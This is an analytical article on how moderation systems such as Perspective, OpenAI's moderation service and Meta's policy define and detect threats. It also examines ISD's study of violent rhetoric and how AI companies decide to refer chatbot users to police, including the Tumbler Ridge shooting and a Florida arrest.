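
Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta all separate threats from rudeness, but they differ over what else counts as a threat. AI companies also have to decide when a chatbot conversation is alarming enough to report to the police, which means judging what the user is likely to do as well as what the words express.

### Perspective's threat score and its closure

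In *peRspective*, a software package for using Perspective, Votta (2019) quotes Jigsaw's definition of an insult as an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or group. Jigsaw defines a threat by the intention to inflict pain, injury or violence, so this covers polite threats but not calls for violence.

This separation is clean on paper, but the model behind it was much less reliable and missed almost all the implicit threats in *ThreatCore*. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation omits. It would not have scored a death threat that came after two paragraphs of complaints about a neighbour.

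Most researchers didn't use Perspective's threat score. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or criticised Perspective and found that later researchers typically kept only the toxicity score and converted it to a yes-or-no label. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of the papers, used it to study online discussion in 50, to filter training text for language models in 29 and to grade the output of such models in 61. The other 18 papers were general critiques.

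This dependence caused problems because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 test on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments used to check whether language models continue them with toxic text. A newer version of Perspective changed the label of about 10,000 fragments from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A researcher comparing scores from different years could easily have mistaken a change in the model for a change in people's behaviour.

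Hartmann and colleagues also object that developers used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the models trained on it. If the filter removed swearing but kept polite threats, a test based on the same score wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Jigsaw announced that it would close Perspective at the end of 2026, saying that AI had advanced and demand for a standalone tool had fallen. It also said it wouldn't help users move to a replacement. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun old studies that used Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, and have asked Jigsaw to publish its models and annotation guidelines.

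The replacements have their own drawbacks. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models that anyone can download, take their definitions from a prompt. A developer could define threats properly there, but two developers with different prompts would be measuring different things.

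### OpenAI's threatening subtypes

OpenAI offers developers a free service for screening text and images. It grew out of a system that Markov and colleagues at the company described in 2022. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the current documentation, lists 13 categories, of which six matter here:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that also includes violence or serious harm towards any target |
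| hate | Hate based on race, religion, disability or another listed characteristic |
| hate/threatening | Hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the group |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or physical injury |
| self-harm/intent | Statements by a speaker who is harming themselves or intends to |

These categories avoid two common faults. Harassment can have any target, so it covers a death threat to a neighbour in a dispute over a fence, even though that isn't hate speech. The separate violence category covers war films and news reports, so they don't have to be classed as threats.

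But neither threatening subtype requires the speaker to intend anything. "I am going to kill you" fits harassment/threatening, and so does "Somebody should break his legs" if the model classifies it as harassment. A message that taunts a man about a beating he got from someone else might fit too. A developer who wanted only threats would need another way to filter out calls for violence and endorsements of it.

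OpenAI has a category for expressed intent, but only for self-harm. A message in which a user says they intend to hurt themselves gets a different label from one that encourages self-harm. OpenAI makes no matching distinction for harm to other people.

The office sentence has the opposite problem, as it contains neither harassing language nor violence. The scores don't seem to follow the hierarchy that the category names suggest, in which a message must be harassment before it can be threatening. That hierarchy would automatically exclude polite threats. In the documentation's sample output, for an image from a war film, harassment/threatening scores 0.0022 and harassment only 0.0012. Both scores are tiny, but a model that strictly enforced the hierarchy couldn't score the subtype higher.

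The threat categories were also harder for the model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. The model scored 0.832 for harassment but 0.637 for harassment/threatening, the lowest of the 13 categories. The gap was smaller between hate (0.790) and hate/threatening (0.711), and the model scored 0.875 for violence.

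Some of the gap may be due to how rare each category is. A classifier that guesses at random gets a score equal to the category's prevalence, so rare categories tend to score lower. OpenAI doesn't report how many examples each category has. The results also don't show whether the false alarms were insults, calls for violence or something else.

These tests date from the model's release in September 2024. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns developers that they may have to recalibrate any policy based on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues criticise this for repeating one of Perspective's main faults, which is that the model can change while its name stays the same.

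### Meta and the language of protest

Meta's *Violence and incitement* rule defines threats of violence to include calls for action and expressions of hope as well as statements of intent, so "Somebody should break his legs" can break the rule. This broad definition can also cover political slogans that nobody means literally.

In its January 2023 decision *Iran Protest Slogan*, the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned Meta's removal of a Facebook post. The post was a cartoon of Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, with the words "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei". The Board reasoned that protesters commonly use the phrase to mean "down with Khamenei", and it found no credible threat in the post.

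The ruling resembles the US Supreme Court's decision in *Watts*. In both cases the speaker named a victim and a death, but the context made the statement political rhetoric. Meta's test for veiled threats, which requires a sign from outside the message, covers the reverse situation, in which someone makes a threat in harmless wording.

### What tripled between 2021 and 2025

The choice of categories affects statistics as well as individual posts. *‘Tick tock traitor’* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that violent rhetoric against 26 prominent US officials rose by 241% between the year to September 2022 and the year to September 2025.

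ISD collected about 16 million posts from X, Reddit, Bluesky, YouTube and online forums, each mentioning an official near a violent word. It used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, to classify a 5% sample of 800,000 posts. About 8,500 of these contained violent rhetoric aimed at one of the officials, and 47% of those targeted Donald Trump.

"Violent rhetoric" covers three kinds of post:

- explicit threats, such as a statement by the writer that they are going to kill the president;
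- implicit threats, meaning veiled, coded or indirect ones;
- "threatening language", which includes death wishes, dehumanising remarks and aggressive language combined with violent imagery.

ISD doesn't give a separate count for each kind, so the study can't show whether threats tripled. The total could have risen just as much if death wishes had multiplied while explicit threats stayed level.

ISD also doesn't separate threats from endorsements. In its example of an implicit threat, the writer is happy that Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, was killed and thinks that Trump and his cabinet should be killed too. The writer endorses one killing and calls for others, but doesn't commit to doing anything. "I hope you die", which ISD gives as an example of threatening language, isn't a threat in the everyday sense either.

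ISD excluded plain insults, calls to imprison officials and ambiguous demands to "get rid of" someone, which could mean voting them out. Yet one of its examples of threatening language demands that somebody "rid the country" of Trump and his supporters, whom the writer calls cockroaches. The main difference from the excluded demands seems to be the dehumanising insult, which helped to turn an ambiguous demand into violent rhetoric.

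#### How much of the rise was about violence

Doctor and colleagues checked whether people were simply posting more. Posts about puppies, pizza and football rose by only 6%, so general growth explains very little of the increase in violent rhetoric. But all mentions of the officials near violent words, counted before any classification, rose by 179%. Violent rhetoric rose by 241%, so its share of these mentions rose by only about 22%.

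Much of the increase came alongside a general surge in posts that put officials' names near violent words. Some of those posts were presumably about real attacks, such as the two attempts to assassinate Trump in 2024. The higher volume still matters to the officials, who receive more hostile posts whatever the percentage. But the increase does not mean that people who mentioned an official in this way had become three times as likely to threaten them.

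The accuracy figures are based on few examples. ISD checked the classifier on 700 posts and found two false positives and two false negatives, with an F1 of 0.80. That score implies eight correct detections, so the precision of 80% comes from only ten flagged posts, and the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

ISD also had to work out whom each post was attacking. For one public figure, 85% of the violent posts that mentioned their X account targeted somebody else, often a judge or another politician the figure had criticised. ISD used another classifier to identify the target, which had an F1 of 0.81 on 500 posts. Without that step, ISD would have counted many threats by an official's supporters as threats against the official.

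### When AI companies call the police

People who type violent thoughts into a chatbot usually aren't addressing a victim. Their messages are closer to the pledges to harm that Hurt and Grant studied, in which the writers who used the most violent vocabulary often took no known steps towards an attack. A threat classifier can help find such messages, but somebody still has to judge whether the writer is dangerous.

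OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how it makes that judgement:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag conversations and accounts.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
3. Staff investigate the most serious cases further, using structured criteria and advice from mental health and behavioural experts.
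4. The company notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The extra context in the second step could reveal a threat that no single message contains. But people have to read it, and according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the small team that does this can't keep up.

#### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

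In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and died from a self-inflicted gunshot wound. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The shooter's messages included disturbing descriptions of violent scenarios, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to tell the police. 1News (2026) reported that the threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police,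 but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, relied on press reports, but OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police.

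OpenAI still described its threshold as "imminent and credible" risk after this change, so the same wording can lead to opposite decisions about the same account. Outsiders can't learn much from the threshold without knowing how staff apply it. O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, which came sixteen days after the attack. OpenAI may therefore have loosened the criteria before the shooting, but the letter doesn't mention whether anyone reviewed accounts OpenAI had already banned.

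The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police had released the shooter's name.

#### More than 200 referrals in three months

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't break the number down by outcome or place, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, also criticizes the lack of an earlier figure for comparison.

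We therefore can't tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals, or how many of the 200 involved a threat in the ordinary sense rather than a plan, a fantasy or a worrying interest in past attacks. Referrals are rare, however. O'Leary put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so OpenAI referred at most about one in a million of them.

These referrals are separate from requests that the authorities make to OpenAI. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests.

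OpenAI is also adding steps short of a police report. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this continues. The announcement doesn't define the warning signs. "Fixation" is a much broader category than threats, and could include a novelist or a frightened victim unless the system considers context.

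#### The Florida arrest

In September 2026, deputies in Florida arrested a 30-year-old woman over messages she had written to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The arrest report quotes a message saying she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" office immediately. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had a new gun (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

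Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and its human reviewers decided to alert the police. Dellinger quotes the company's published exception to its privacy rules, which allows disclosure in an emergency that "may result in imminent physical harm or death" if the information could help prevent it. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a local report that the company had judged the threat credible. Anthropic had not confirmed the case by October 5, when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

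The messages are easy to classify from their text alone. Together they include a target, a weapon and a time, so they would probably have met even OpenAI's older criteria. But the stated time passed without an attack, and the woman told deputies that she used Claude like a diary. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, which in Florida carries up to 15 years in prison.

Whether a diary entry can be a threat depends on the definition. In the everyday sense, an entry is a threat if it expresses an intention to harm someone. Fraser's definition also requires an attempt to intimidate the addressee, and here the addressee was a chatbot. Since *Counterman*, American prosecutors must also show that the writer was at least reckless about whether others would find the words threatening. That may be hard to prove if she believed nobody else would read them.

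#### Privacy, safety and unknown error rates

Supporters of reporting users to the police can point to Tumbler Ridge, where someone OpenAI's staff had discussed calling the police about later killed eight people. A police visit might have changed the outcome. Canadian ministers pressed the company on this, and it agreed to set up direct contacts with the country's police.

The privacy objection is that people tell chatbots things they wouldn't say to anyone else, and most who describe violence won't commit it. OpenAI made a version of this argument after the shooting. According to Edelson, it told the *Globe and Mail* that frequent referrals could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Users who fear a police visit may also stop mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot that could direct them to help.

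Both arguments are reasonable, and how much weight each deserves depends on how often the companies are wrong. We can't judge that from individual cases in the news, because users whom reviewers correctly left alone don't get reported. Tumbler Ridge became known because it was a missed case that ended in a massacre, and the Florida messages became known because they led to an arrest.

It is also hard to estimate recall or precision from the total number of referrals. Suppose ten ChatGPT users were preparing attacks in the third quarter. If the 200 referrals OpenAI reported included eight of them, recall was 80% and precision 4%. If the referrals included only one, recall was 10% and precision 0.5%.

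Even a record of what happened next would leave some doubt, because a referral that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and what it calls relevant data. To estimate errors from that data, readers would need to know what police found after each referral, and how many of the users whom staff reviewed but didn't refer later hurt someone.
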